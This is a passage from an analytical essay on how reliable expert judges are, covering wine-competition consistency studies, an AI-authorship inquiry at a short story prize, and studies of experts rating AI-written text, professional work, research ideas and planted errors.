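The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spent a month investigating. According to its director-general's statement, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026), the foundation talked to all the regional winners about how they had written their stories and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped files. It did not use AI detectors because it had concerns about consent and ownership of unpublished work, and thought detectors could not settle the matter alone. It concluded that none of the winners had used AI to write their stories. Nazir's story later won the overall prize.

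The foundation had better evidence than its critics, and people who had seen only the published stories had no comparable basis for overruling it. Drafts and dated files record how a story developed, while detectors and readers have only the finished text to go on. A dishonest writer could forge drafts, but would also have to discuss them convincingly with the investigators.

Desai and colleagues nevertheless wrote that Granta "was not naive, but just a few months early" in asking Claude, although they also noted that the foundation had cleared the author. If the foundation was right, Claude's answer was a confident false positive. Their argument is about what chatbots can do now. The strongest models they tested came out months after Granta asked, and one from 2025, GPT-5.2, was right about the prose only 75% of the time.

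Granta's relationship with the prize appears to have ended. Farook refers to a change in the magazine's editorial policy, thanks it for publishing the winners for more than a decade and looks forward to finding new platforms.

The foundation has begun discussing with other organisations how literary prizes should use AI checkers. The answer depends heavily on the false positive rate. If people had written all 7,806 entries, a checker that wrongly flags 5% of human work, the highest rate on recent news articles, would flag about 390 of them. At 0.01%, the rate for Gemini 4 Carbon on the public collections, it would flag about one.

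Checking only the five winners reduces the number of accusations, but an honest writer could still be flagged. With a 5% false positive rate, there is a 23% chance of flagging at least one of five honest winners. With a 0.01% rate, the chance is about one in 2,000. Nobody has measured the rate on prize-winning stories from the Caribbean or on stories that their authors dictated, and it could differ from both figures. A wrongly flagged writer would need to produce drafts, as the 2026 winners did, and one who had kept none might be unable to prove their innocence.

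## How consistent wine judges are

Wine is well suited to testing the reliability of expert judges because a judge facing dozens of unmarked glasses can taste the same wine three times without knowing it, whereas a teacher would recognise an essay the second time.

### Three glasses from one bottle

Robert Hodgson taught oceanography and statistics and owned a small winery in northern California. He began studying wine competitions after his own wines won at some events and got nothing at others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*.

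From 2005 to 2008, Hodgson tested 65 to 70 judges a year at the California State Fair wine competition (*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, 2008). Each panel of four expert judges received a set of 30 wines, with three samples from the same bottle hidden among them. Because the three samples were the same wine, any difference in the scores a judge gave them came from the judge or the tasting conditions.

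About 10% of the judges put all three glasses of the same wine in one medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a Bronze to a Gold. The rest were somewhere in between, giving one glass a Bronze and another a Silver, for example. A judge who chose at random among Gold, Silver, Bronze and no award would give all three glasses the same result once in 16 tries, so some of the most consistent judges may have been lucky.

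Hodgson also used analysis of variance, which splits the variation in a panel's scores by source. Some of the variation comes from differences between the wines, and the rest from other sources, such as a judge who scores more harshly than the others or changes her mind about a wine she has already tasted. The awards depended solely on the wine in only about half of the panels.

A larger Australian study had results more favorable to the judges. *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (Gawel and Godden, 2008) used scores from 571 people who took an advanced tasting course over 15 years, three quarters of them winemakers. The tasters knew that the course was testing them, but not which wines in each large flight were duplicates. About two thirds were reliable on red wines and half on whites. A taster's two scores for the same wine fell into the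 same quality category at moderate to very high rates.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Gawell and Godden counted a taster as reliable if her two sets of scores had a statistically significant correlation, meaning one too strong to put down to chance. That test is easier to pass than giving three glasses of the same wine the same medal, because a taster could pass it while scoring every wine two points higher the second time. The study didn't find that tasters had become more or less consistent over the 15 years.

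Neither study compared the judges' confidence with their results.

### Gold at one competition and nothing at another

Hodgson (2009), in *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, compared the results of wines entered in several competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three, 47% won at least one Gold, but 84% of those Gold winners received no award in at least one other competition.

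These figures are weaker evidence against the judges than they seem, because a wine that enters many competitions has many chances to win and to fail. If a wine had a 12% chance of Gold at each of five competitions, whatever its quality, it would win at least one Gold 47% of the time. The stronger evidence is that a wine that had won Gold at one competition was no more likely than any other to win Gold at the next, as would happen if the judges awarded Golds at random.

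Hodgson's result may be partly due to wineries avoiding paying to enter wines they think are poor. If the entries are all fairly good, judges have to make fine distinctions, and their scores will correlate less than they would on a full range of wines. The result therefore doesn't show that judges would fail to separate good wine from bad.

Competitions also use different standards. De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, compared five of the largest.

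| Competition | Award for 90 points | Entries that win a medal |
|---|---|---|
| Decanter World Wine Awards | Silver | 82% |
| International Wine Challenge | Silver | 71% |
| International Wine & Spirit Competition | Gold | 83% |
| Mundus Vini | Gold | 30% |
| Concours Mondial de Bruxelles | Gold | 30% |

A shopper who sees a Gold sticker can't tell how strict the competition was. But differences in strictness can't explain Hodgson's finding by themselves. If judges everywhere had ranked the wines in the same order, the wines that won Gold at a strict competition would also have won Gold at a lenient one, and the Golds would have clustered on the best wines.

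### What a panel repairs

Robert Ashton's 2012 review of research on experienced wine judges found an average reliability of about 0.50 and an average consensus of about 0.34. These figures are correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Both were lower than in the other professions he compared, including medicine and auditing.

Much of the disagreement between judges comes from each judge's own inconsistency. If two judges had identical tastes, but each judge's scores correlated with their own earlier scores at only 0.50, their scores would also correlate with each other at 0.50. The actual correlation between judges is 0.34, so only the drop from 0.50 to 0.34 has to come from differences in taste or standards.

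Other data give similar or somewhat better results. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) reports that correlations between pairs of judges at the 2019 California State Fair fell mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. *Rate the Raters* (Bodington, 2021) analysed 54 judges' scores for 2,811 competition wines. Most judges' scores had a strong positive correlation with their colleagues', but about 10% gave scores that looked random. Some of that 10% may have unusual but stable tastes, since the test compared judges with each other and not with their own repeat scores.

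Competitions use panels because averaging cancels out some of the inconsistency. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much:

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

*r* is the average correlation between two judges, *k* is the number of judges on the panel, and *R* is the expected correlation between the panel's average scores and those of another panel of the same size and type. With Ashton's consensus figure of 0.34 and four judges, *R* is (4 × 0.34) / (1 + 3 × 0.34), or 0.67. A panel of four is therefore about twice as consistent as one judge, but a second panel would still rank many of the wines differently. Raising *R* to 0.90 would take 18 judges. If *r* were 0.7, at the top of the range in the State Fair data, four judges would be enough.

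Gawel and Godden found that combining three tasters' scores improved consistency for red wines, though the benefit was less clear for whites.

The formula counts all agreement among judges as a sign of a good panel, including agreement that comes from shared mistakes. Suppose the true quality of the wines in a competition varies with a standard deviation of four points, and each judge adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of six. Suppose also that all the judges like dark wines, and that darkness has nothing to do with quality. This preference typically moves each wine's score up or down by three points, the same amount for every judge.

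| | Independent errors only | With the shared preference |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two judges | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Predicted consistency of a panel of four (*R*) | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Correlation of the panel's average with true quality | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The preference makes the panel worse, even though the panel looks better. Averaging four judges' scores halves the independent error from six points to three, and averaging a hundred judges' scores would reduce it to 0.6. The three-point shared error would stay the same however many judges the competition hired.

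The Decanter and International Wine & Spirit panels decide scores by discussion, according to De Nicolò and Dubois. Discussion may correct a careless score, but it can also spread one persuasive judge's mistake to others who would not have made it alone, much as Bredius's endorsement of the *Emmaus* spread his error.

### Price, labels and colour

Several well-known experiments identify cues that could produce shared errors, though popular accounts often misdescribe who took part and what they did.

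The most famous price experiment is a 2008 brain-scanning study, *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*. According to Caltech's *Wine study shows price influences perception*, twenty volunteers tasted what they thought were five wines, priced from $5 to $90 a bottle. There were only three wines, two of which appeared twice at different prices. The volunteers liked a $90 wine much more when they saw its real price than when it was labelled $10. Activity also rose in a brain region that researchers associate with pleasantness. When the volunteers tasted all five samples again without prices, they liked the cheapest wine best.

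Antonio Rangel, the Caltech economist who led the work, cautioned that its firm finding was the brain activity and that he had no direct evidence that people truly enjoyed the wine more. He also thought it sensible to use price as a clue, since expensive wine is usually better. In a follow-up, *How context alters value*, every wine actually cost €12, but the researchers told participants that a bottle cost €3, €6 or €18. They rotated the prices among the wines, so a difference in quality could not produce the effect.

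Neither experiment was designed to test wine judges, so headlines about fooled experts need other evidence. Bodington cites an experiment by Ashton in which judges rated New Jersey wines higher when told they came from California, and Californian wines lower when told they came from New Jersey. Art professionals responded similarly to a museum's mark.

Labels can change descriptions as well as scores. Brochet served 57 people the same ordinary Bordeaux twice, a week apart, with one label presenting it as a table wine and the other as a grand cru. He reports the experiment in *Tasting*, a prize application based on his doctoral research in Bordeaux. Tasters used the word "good" 40 times for the supposed grand cru and 12 times for the table wine. They used "weak" nine times for the supposed grand cru and 27 times for the table wine. Brochet calls the tasters only "subjects", so the result is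 limited evidence about professionals in particular.

The participants in another Bordeaux experiment were undergraduates in oenology, the study of wine, and nobody asked them what colour the wine was. People often cite the experiment as proof that wine experts can't tell red from white. Russo (2024), in *Visual cues can be deceptive*, for instance, describes the participants as 54 professionals.

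In *The Color of Odors*, Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001) ran the experiment in two sessions. In the first, each student smelled and tasted a white and a red Bordeaux, listed words for their smells, and marked which wine had more of each smell. A week later, the students used their own lists to compare the same white wine with a portion of it dyed red. They mostly described the dyed wine with the words they had used for the real red, such as blackcurrant and cherry.

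The students had to assign each smell to one glass or the other, even if the two smelled the same, in which case colour was the only obvious basis for choosing. People may also have been able to detect the dye slightly without seeing it. In another test, 50 people who couldn't see the colour tried to pick the odd one out of three glasses, some dyed and some not. They succeeded in 120 of 300 attempts. Morrot and colleagues treated this as no better than guessing, but guessing would give about 100 successes, and would reach 120 only about 1% of the time. Still, such a faint difference is very unlikely to make a white wine smell of cherries.

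*How to transform the odor of a white wine into a red* (Twistel, Von Castell and Oberfeld-Twistel, 2022) reports the same effect in a better test, in which people rated the strength of each smell instead of being forced to choose. Red-wine smells seemed stronger when the white wine was dyed red. When black glasses hid the colour, people detected some of the same smells in the undyed white, but more weakly than in a real red. The researchers suggest that a red colour draws attention to smells that are already there. If so, the tasters were suggestible but not entirely wrong.

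In *The odor of colors*, Ballester, Abdi and Langlois (2009) asked experts and novices to sort 18 wines by color, using only smell and dark glasses. Both groups could identify reds and whites, but not rosés, and the experts did no better than the novices. Morrot and colleagues had reported a success rate of about 70% for telling red from white in their own tests without sight, where guessing would give 50%.

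Colour may even make judges look more reliable. Gawell and Godden suggest that their tasters were more consistent when rescoring reds because they judged quality partly by depth of colour. Two glasses of the same wine have the same colour, so a judge who relied on it would be consistent whether or not it indicated quality. Most competitions hide the label, but judges can still see the wine, and Decanter also tells its judges the price band.

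### Tired palates, faults and medal cut-offs

Judges can fairly object that tasting thirty wines in a row is an unnatural way to drink. Bodington lists several ways the order of tasting may affect scores. Palates tire, flavours carry over from one glass to the next, and some judges say it is tempting to overrate a dry, acidic wine after several sweet ones. Wine also changes as it warms and is exposed to air, so three glasses from one bottle may taste different by the time a judge reaches them.

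This is a good defence of the judges' ability but not of the medals, because the wines that wineries pay to enter go through the same long flights and can lose a Gold by following a sweet wine. One study that Bodington cites found that knowledgeable tasters were more likely than others to favour the first and last wines in a sequence, so experience may not protect against order effects.

Judges also agree more about bad wine than about good wine, and Hodgson found them more consistent in what they disliked. *Wine Stars & Bars* (Bodington, 2025) proposes a "vinegar axiom" that even a weak judge can spot a very flawed wine and will agree with skilled judges about it. The axiom is a thought experiment, but it fits Hodgson's result. A competition may be quite good at screening out faulty wines but poor at choosing among the sound ones, which is the purpose of Gold medals.

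Judges sometimes disagree because they use different criteria. Bodington reports that in discussions after tastings, one judge described looking for wines typical of their kind, another for quality, and a third for wines he liked. Others had adjusted their scores to their guess at a wine's price, or scored generously because medals help keep a competition in business. Clearer instructions might reduce this kind of disagreement, but they would not make an individual judge's scores more consistent with each other.

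Medals also exaggerate small differences. A judge could describe three glasses in almost the same words, score them 89, 90 and 91, and give one a Silver and the other two a Gold. Suppose a wine would average 91 points over many tastings, Gold starts at 90, and individual scores have a standard deviation of three points. One judge would deny the wine a Gold 37% of the time, and a panel of four independent judges would deny it 25% of the time. The same panel would also give a Gold to a wine that averaged 89 points 25% of the time.

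Real scores may bunch near the medal cut-offs, where a point matters most. Bodington describes an analysis of 8,400 scores from a system with cut-offs at 80, 85 and 90. The analysis found spikes just below each cut-off, probably because some judges chose the medal before the number.

### Ratings as random draws

Recent work treats this variation as a normal part of every score. Bodington models each rating as one draw from a hidden distribution that varies by judge and wine. Most competitions collect only one rating from each judge for each wine, so organizers can't tell whether a 92 is typical of how that judge would rate the wine or unusually high by chance.

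Adding up the scores loses further information. If three judges score a wine from 1 to 5, the scores 3, 3, 3 and 1, 3, 5 both add up to 9, although the first panel agreed and the second was split. Bodington applies this to the white wines at the Judgment of Paris, a 1976 blind tasting in which French judges ranked a Californian Chardonnay above white Burgundies. Nine judges scoring from 0 to 20 could give each wine 794 billion combinations of scores, and billions of those could have the same total. He asks whether the judges' apparent consensus was a random illusion.

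The judges' scores are better evidence of how much they agreed than the number of combinations, which would be just as large if all nine judges had agreed perfectly. Their agreement about the ranking was 0.43 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). That corresponds to an average correlation of a little over 0.35 between two judges' rankings, close to Ashton's figure for consensus. The judges talked while they were scoring, which may have increased their agreement.

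Bodington prefers to estimate the probability that a judge would choose each wine as the best. The Plackett–Luce model, which he uses for this, gives every wine a strength *v*, and the probability that wine *i* comes first is

*P*(*i* first) = *vᵢ* / Σ *vⱼ*

where the sum covers all the wines in the flight. The model then applies the same rule to the remaining wines to get second place, and so on. If two wines had strengths of 3 and 2 and no others were competing, the first would win 60% of the time. A result in that form tells a buyer how close the contest was, which a Gold and a Silver do not.

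De Nicolò and Dubois would keep medals but change how competitions award them. They rescale each judge's scores to the same average and spread, so that a harsh judge or one who uses the whole scale doesn't get extra influence. They then group wines into classes separated by statistically significant differences, so that a wine with 89 points doesn't miss a Gold that goes to an indistinguishable wine with 90. On data from a real competition, this made scores less variable and awards more stable. The method can't remove a preference that all the judges share, because rescaling leaves each judge's ranking unchanged.

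Some organisations now track individual tasters. *Enhancing Wine Sensory Evaluation* (2026), a report for the commission that oversees Portugal's Vinho Verde wines, develops a program that measures how far each taster's scores are from the panel's median. This can identify erratic scorers, but it would also mark down a taster who noticed a fault everyone else missed, unless the laboratory checked her against hidden repeats or wines with known faults.

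## How experts rate the quality of AI work

Like wine judges, experts who rate AI work have no answer key. They may also believe, rightly or wrongly, that a machine made the work, and let this affect their rating. Researchers usually hide the origin to prevent this, but the style can still reveal it.

### Trained writers against three models

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 trained writers compete with three language models. Nearly all the writers had studied for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) at a leading American writing programme. They wrote 150 passages of 200 to 450 words, each imitating one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Cormac McCarthy. Three writers imitated each author. For each passage, the writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and a summary of a real passage whose content they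 had to cover.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions and samples. Chakrabarty and Dhillon then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, making a separate model for each author. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to turn each summary back into the passage. They left the passages that the writers were imitating out of the training data.

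The judges saw two unlabelled passages with the same content, one by a person and one by a model, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the closer imitation. The 28 writers were the expert judges but never judged their own work, and 131 college-educated members of the public were the lay judges. Three experts and five lay judges assessed each pair. The table shows how often the majority chose the AI passage.

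| | Experts | Lay judges |
|---|---|---|
| Better written: prompted models | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Better written: fine-tuned models | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Closer imitation: prompted models | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Closer imitation: fine-tuned models | 81.1% | 80.0% |

The experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of pairs when the models had only a prompt, but preferred AI writing in 62% of pairs after fine-tuning.

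Majority voting makes these preferences look stronger than any one expert's. A companion paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), analyses each choice made by the same 28 experts and by 516 lay readers. Individual experts chose the fine-tuned passage as the better written about 58% of the time. The paper reports most results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. For example, the odds ratio of 8.16 for which passage was the closer imitation corresponds to experts choosing the AI passage 74% of the time.

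The 62% figure also comes from only 30 AI passages, each compared with three human passages, so one unusually good AI passage could win three pairs. But this is unlikely to explain the rise from 17% to 62%. Dropping the other two models doesn't explain it either, since GPT-4o won only 12% of its pairs before fine-tuning.

The experts agreed with each other much more than the lay readers did. Agreement was measured by kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When experts judged which passage was better written, their kappa was 0.41 for prompted models and 0.67 for fine-tuned models. Lay readers in the companion paper scored 0.08 and 0.12, respectively.

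The judges' written reasons also suggest that the experts shared a standard. The experts discussed the narrator's voice and the imagery, and two of them sometimes praised the same phrase. Lay judges more often rewarded writing that was easy to follow. One found the sentences unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for writing long sentences.

But judges can share a standard because they had the same training. One of the writers said that an MFA "pushes you to write in this very specific and sort of odd way", and that students arrive having read the same books. Judges with a different background might agree with each other just as closely but choose different passages.

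### What the writers said when they learned the origin

A few weeks later, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the 28 writers. Before the interview, each writer received 15 pairs of passages in which a judge had preferred the AI passage. In ten pairs, the losing passage was the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had chosen the AI passage over a colleague's.

Many of the experts were upset. One said they were "pretty horrified" and had thought they were better at distinguishing AI writing. Another, who often edits school essays and felt able to spot AI-generated ones, found the passages from fine-tuned models frightening. A third admitted looking mainly for readability and worried that they had picked the easier passage over the more original one. Several decided that the value of writing lies more in the process or the human experience behind it than in the finished text.

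These remarks suggest that some writers had been overconfident about recognising AI text, but nobody had asked them to identify the AI passages or say how sure they were. Preferring an AI passage was also not a mistake, because the writers were asked which passage was better written.

The interviews may also have shaken the writers' confidence more than the results justified. The AI had won all 15 pairs, although the experts had preferred the human passage in most pairs with prompted models. A writer who concluded from these pairs that they could no longer recognise good writing was relying on a very one-sided sample.

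### Why the experts' preference reversed

The experts might have changed their standards between the two sets of pairs. Fine-tuning might have improved the AI passages or removed the signs that a machine wrote them.

A change in the experts' standards is the least likely explanation. The same people answered the same question, and for the 30 authors they compared the AI passages with the same human ones. They also agreed more with each other about quality, which would be surprising if some of them had been changing their minds about what good writing is. Some writers questioned their standards in the interviews, but the interviews took place after they had finished judging.

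Fine-tuning changed the AI text. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuning removed habits such as heavy use of clichés. The experts also gave literary reasons for choosing fine-tuned passages. One preferred an imitation of Marilynne Robinson for the rhythm of its repeated clauses and thought the human writer struggled to find a rhythm.

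It is much harder to tell whether the experts were responding to better writing or to the loss of clues about its origin. Among the prompted passages, experts were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more clearly AI-generated. This link largely disappeared after fine-tuning. But an expert could reject a passage for its clichés either because they are bad writing or because they made her suspect a chatbot, and the choice would look the same. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and the experts' choices, and the three features of style that the researchers measured together accounted for about 25%, leaving the rest unexplained.

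An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing experts both kinds of AI passage with true and false labels. If prompted passages still lost when labelled as human, the writing itself would be the problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues could also have asked the experts, after each choice, which passage they thought was AI-generated and how sure they were. The researchers kept all the judging blind and say that testing the effect of disclosing the origin needs a separate experiment.

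The study doesn't show that models write better than trained writers in general. Neither the models nor the writers wrote a whole story, and the fine-tuned models had learned from an author's complete works, whereas the writers saw 20 samples. The writers were also MFA students, who are supposed to develop their own voice and may not be especially good mimics.

### Blind comparisons of professional work

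*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, applied a similar method to ordinary professional work. Experts from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, wrote tasks based on their own jobs and produced the finished documents. They had an average of 14 years' experience. Other experts in the same occupation then compared those documents with a model's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts rated the document from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the human one in 47.6% of comparisons.

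Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict *H* as 1 if the grader preferred the model's document, 0 if she preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie, then averaged this quantity over pairs of graders who had assessed the same document:

agreement = 1 − |*H₁* − *H₂*|

If one grader records a tie and the other prefers one document, the pair counts as half an agreement, so 71% is not the share of identical verdicts. It is also only 21 percentage points above the 50% agreement expected if both graders chose between the documents at random.

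This much disagreement can make a weak model look closer to human experts than it is. If each comparison has a right answer, nobody gives a tie, and graders make mistakes independently, 71% agreement means that each grader is wrong about 18% of the time. A model that did better work than the experts on 20% of tasks would then appear to win 31%, because it would gain more wins from grading mistakes on the other 80% of tasks than it would lose from mistakes on the 20%. The real distortion is probably smaller, since graders agreed more about weaker models.

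Patwardhan and colleagues had more experts rate a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's. In about 29%, the expert thought it was bad or catastrophic, and in most of the rest, usable but weaker. The researchers did not report the same check on GPT-5's wins, though a second expert would presumably have overturned some of those too.

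The graders may also have recognised some of the models. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Presentation also mattered. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files for errors, especially in layout, and made some other technical changes, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Graders were right to count layout, because a client would care about a garbled slide, but a single overall verdict doesn't show how much of a win came from layout and how much from accuracy.

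### Why agreement on a checklist does not establish quality

Experts agree far more when they apply specific criteria. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks involving drawings, maps and other visual material, gives graders a checklist for each task. The checklists average 71 criteria, such as whether a calculated value falls within a stated tolerance. A test on 50 tasks covered only the more heavily weighted criteria. Three experts marked each of these as pass or fail without knowing which model had done the work, and they agreed 99.8% of the time, on the same measure as GDPval.

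Singh and colleagues say such high agreement is expected because the criteria are objective checks. A single expert had written each task's checklist, with weights from 1 to 5, and a second had reviewed the task. The graders therefore didn't have to decide which criteria to include or how much each should count.

Those decisions can determine which work looks best. Suppose graders check each of two reports on ten points of accuracy and ten of layout, and they all agree on every point.

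| | Accuracy checks passed | Layout checks passed | Score if accuracy counts for half | Score if accuracy counts for three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 9 | 5 | 70% | 80% |
| Report B | 7 | 9 | 80% | 75% |

Two graders who agreed on the facts could still prefer different pieces of work because they weighed those facts differently. In GDPval, each grader had to decide how much weight to give each factor, which probably explains some of the disagreement. A checklist sets the weights in advance for everyone, so graders would agree just as often if the weights were wrong.

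A checklist can also leave something out. One example task released with MKA asks for a report ranking council buildings in Nottingham for rooftop solar panels. A report might rank the right five buildings but contain an invented estimate of the savings. If no criterion covered the estimate, every grader could apply the checklist correctly and still give the report a perfect score.

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this weakness in their benchmark, which grades models' answers to business school cases against checklists based on instructors' solutions. They also had three people with business school grading experience write their own checklists and mark the same ten answers. The graders often gave the same answer different marks, yet they found all of the benchmark's automatically generated checklists acceptable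 or mostly acceptable. An expert can therefore approve a checklist that would give a different score from the one she wrote herself.

How the criteria are combined also affects how good a model looks. In Patel and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on average, but it met every criterion on only 49.6% of the questions. It looks like a strong analyst by the first measure, but the second suggests that someone should review its work before using it.

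Researchers could test whether a checklist captures quality by comparing its scores with the overall choices of experts who haven't seen it. A better test would compare the scores with what happened when somebody used the work. In the solar example, researchers would check whether panels on the recommended roofs produced the expected electricity.

### Labels on identical text

Blind tests are necessary only if knowing the origin changes people's ratings, and the recent evidence on this is mixed. Haverals and Martin (2025) tested this in *The human-authorship halo* using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write versions in 30 of these styles, then showed 556 people Queneau's version beside GPT-4's and asked which better matched the style. One group saw no labels, another saw true labels, and a third saw the labels swapped.

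People chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% when it was labeled as Queneau's. Switching the labels therefore shifted their choices by 13.7 percentage points. It shifted the choices of thirteen AI models given the same task by 34.3 points, so replacing the human judges with models would have increased the bias.

The labels also named Queneau, a celebrated author, so part of the effect on people may come from respect for him rather than dislike of AI. Haverals and Martin tested neutral labels, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and found a similar bias, but only with the AI judges.

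Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found that authorship labels had no reliable effect on ratings. Their 254 participants each read one story of about 200 words, labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or unlabelled, and rated its creativity, its originality and how much they enjoyed it. This result may not conflict with Haverals and Martin's. A label can easily sway a choice between two similar passages, but these participants read only one story and had no other passage to favour. The study was also fairly small, with about 85 people per group, so it had a roughly even chance of missing an effect as large as the one Haverals and Martin found.

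Ratings may also depend on what the label discloses. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), every AI reviewer gave research a lower mark when told that its author was an AI, but none gave a significantly lower mark when told that a human author had used AI to help with the writing, code or research.

Neither study of human readers describes its participants as experts, so it's unclear how much an AI label would sway a professional editor. Training may not protect much against the influence of labels, since the Museum of Modern Art's mark raised art professionals' ratings of the same photograph but did not affect lay people's. One writer Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed said that "you want to always be picking the person", which suggests that a label would have influenced at least that judge.

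Rating work lower because it is labelled as AI can be reasonable. Someone buying a memoir, for example, may care whether the events happened to a real person. But the label doesn't help a judge decide which of two passages better imitates Cockney, one of the styles in Queneau's book.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

All of these studies compare experts with each other or with themselves. Researchers more rarely check experts' ratings of AI work against what happened later. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did so for research ideas about language models. In an earlier blind study, expert reviewers had rated ideas from an AI system as more novel than ideas from human researchers, and expected them to work better. For the new study, 43 researchers carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, assigned at random within each researcher's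 preferred topics. They spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote short papers about the results. A new group of 58 reviewers then rated the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
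| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Reviewers had overrated the AI ideas on every measure. The human ideas kept almost the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, so the reviewers had not been too generous to everyone. The AI ideas finished slightly behind the human ideas, but with only 43 projects the difference is not statistically significant. Counting each of the 181 reviews separately makes it significant on most measures, but this overstates the evidence because four or five reviewers read each project.

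Poor execution probably doesn't explain the fall. Reviewers thought both groups of projects followed the original ideas about equally well, and they gave the code the same average score. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes Si and colleagues' explanation that reviewers often speculate about an untested idea but can look at the experimental results of a finished project. This explains why scores would change, but not why they fell so much further for AI ideas. Reviewers may have taken a detailed, original-sounding proposal as a sign of careful thought. That may be a fair assumption about a human researcher, but a model can easily produce such a proposal.

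The first ratings also poorly predicted which individual ideas would turn out best. On most measures, an idea's score before the experiments correlated only weakly with its score afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those that had most excited reviewers even tended to end up with lower excitement scores. Some of this is probably noise, since reviewers disagree with each other and there were few projects.

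The later scores are still experts' opinions, although better informed ones, and a project that fails after three months can succeed after a year. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the study doesn't measure the quality of current models' ideas. It also didn't compare reviewers' confidence with their accuracy. It does show that a group of experts can misjudge AI proposals in one direction while judging human ones about right on average.

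Reviewers rarely get this kind of feedback in their normal work, including on AI safety research proposals, because funders almost never learn what the projects they rejected would have achieved.

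## How often experts catch planted and hidden errors

Learning whether an expert was right about a research idea can take months of experiments. Researchers can score flaw detection much sooner by planting the flaws themselves. They insert known errors into some of the material, leave the rest alone, and measure both the catch rate (the share of planted errors that reviewers flag) and the false positive rate.

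A catch rate means little without a false positive rate, since a reviewer who flagged everything would catch every error. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems that check AI-written medical notes against consultation transcripts. One system, used with its simplest rule, flagged 98.7% of the error-free notes.

### What planted errors cannot measure

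Researchers who plant errors decide how hard they are to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) first planted errors in psychology papers, but AI models found them too easily for the test to be useful. He made it harder by deleting important sentences as well as inserting mistakes. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) discarded eight of its 34 planted errors, either because experts disagreed about the right answer or because spotting the error took knowledge that the material did not supply. This made the test fairer but probably easier, and it removed errors that needed outside knowledge, for which an expert's knowledge of the subject would matter most.

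The original documents also have to be accurate, which is hard to ensure. Fox's team used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with the consultation transcripts, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. No person confirmed these discrepancies, so the true number may be lower, but the team still had to correct the notes before planting errors in them.

A bigger problem is that researchers can plant only the errors they think of. In a separate audit, the same team found that two of three commercial AI note-taking products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. A researcher who planted only wrong doses and missing allergies would not learn whether doctors notice invented examinations.

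Even for familiar errors, the overall catch rate depends on the mix. If *sₖ* is the share of real errors that are of type *k*, and reviewers catch a share *cₖ* of that type, then

overall catch rate = Σ *sₖcₖ*

A planted-error study measures how often reviewers catch each type of error it includes (*cₖ*), but not each type's share of the errors in real documents (*sₖ*). Suppose reviewers catch 60% of wrong facts and 20% of omissions. They would catch 40% of errors in a test with equal numbers of each, but 28% in real documents where omissions make up 80% of the errors. That mix is realistic for AI-written medical notes, since omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in three audits that Fox and colleagues cite.

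Litvak suggests estimating the total number of errors in real papers from the number that reviewers find. If reviewers catch 10% of a given type of error, there should be about ten times as many as they found. He points out that this fails for any type that nobody ever catches.

### Catch rates among doctors and teachers

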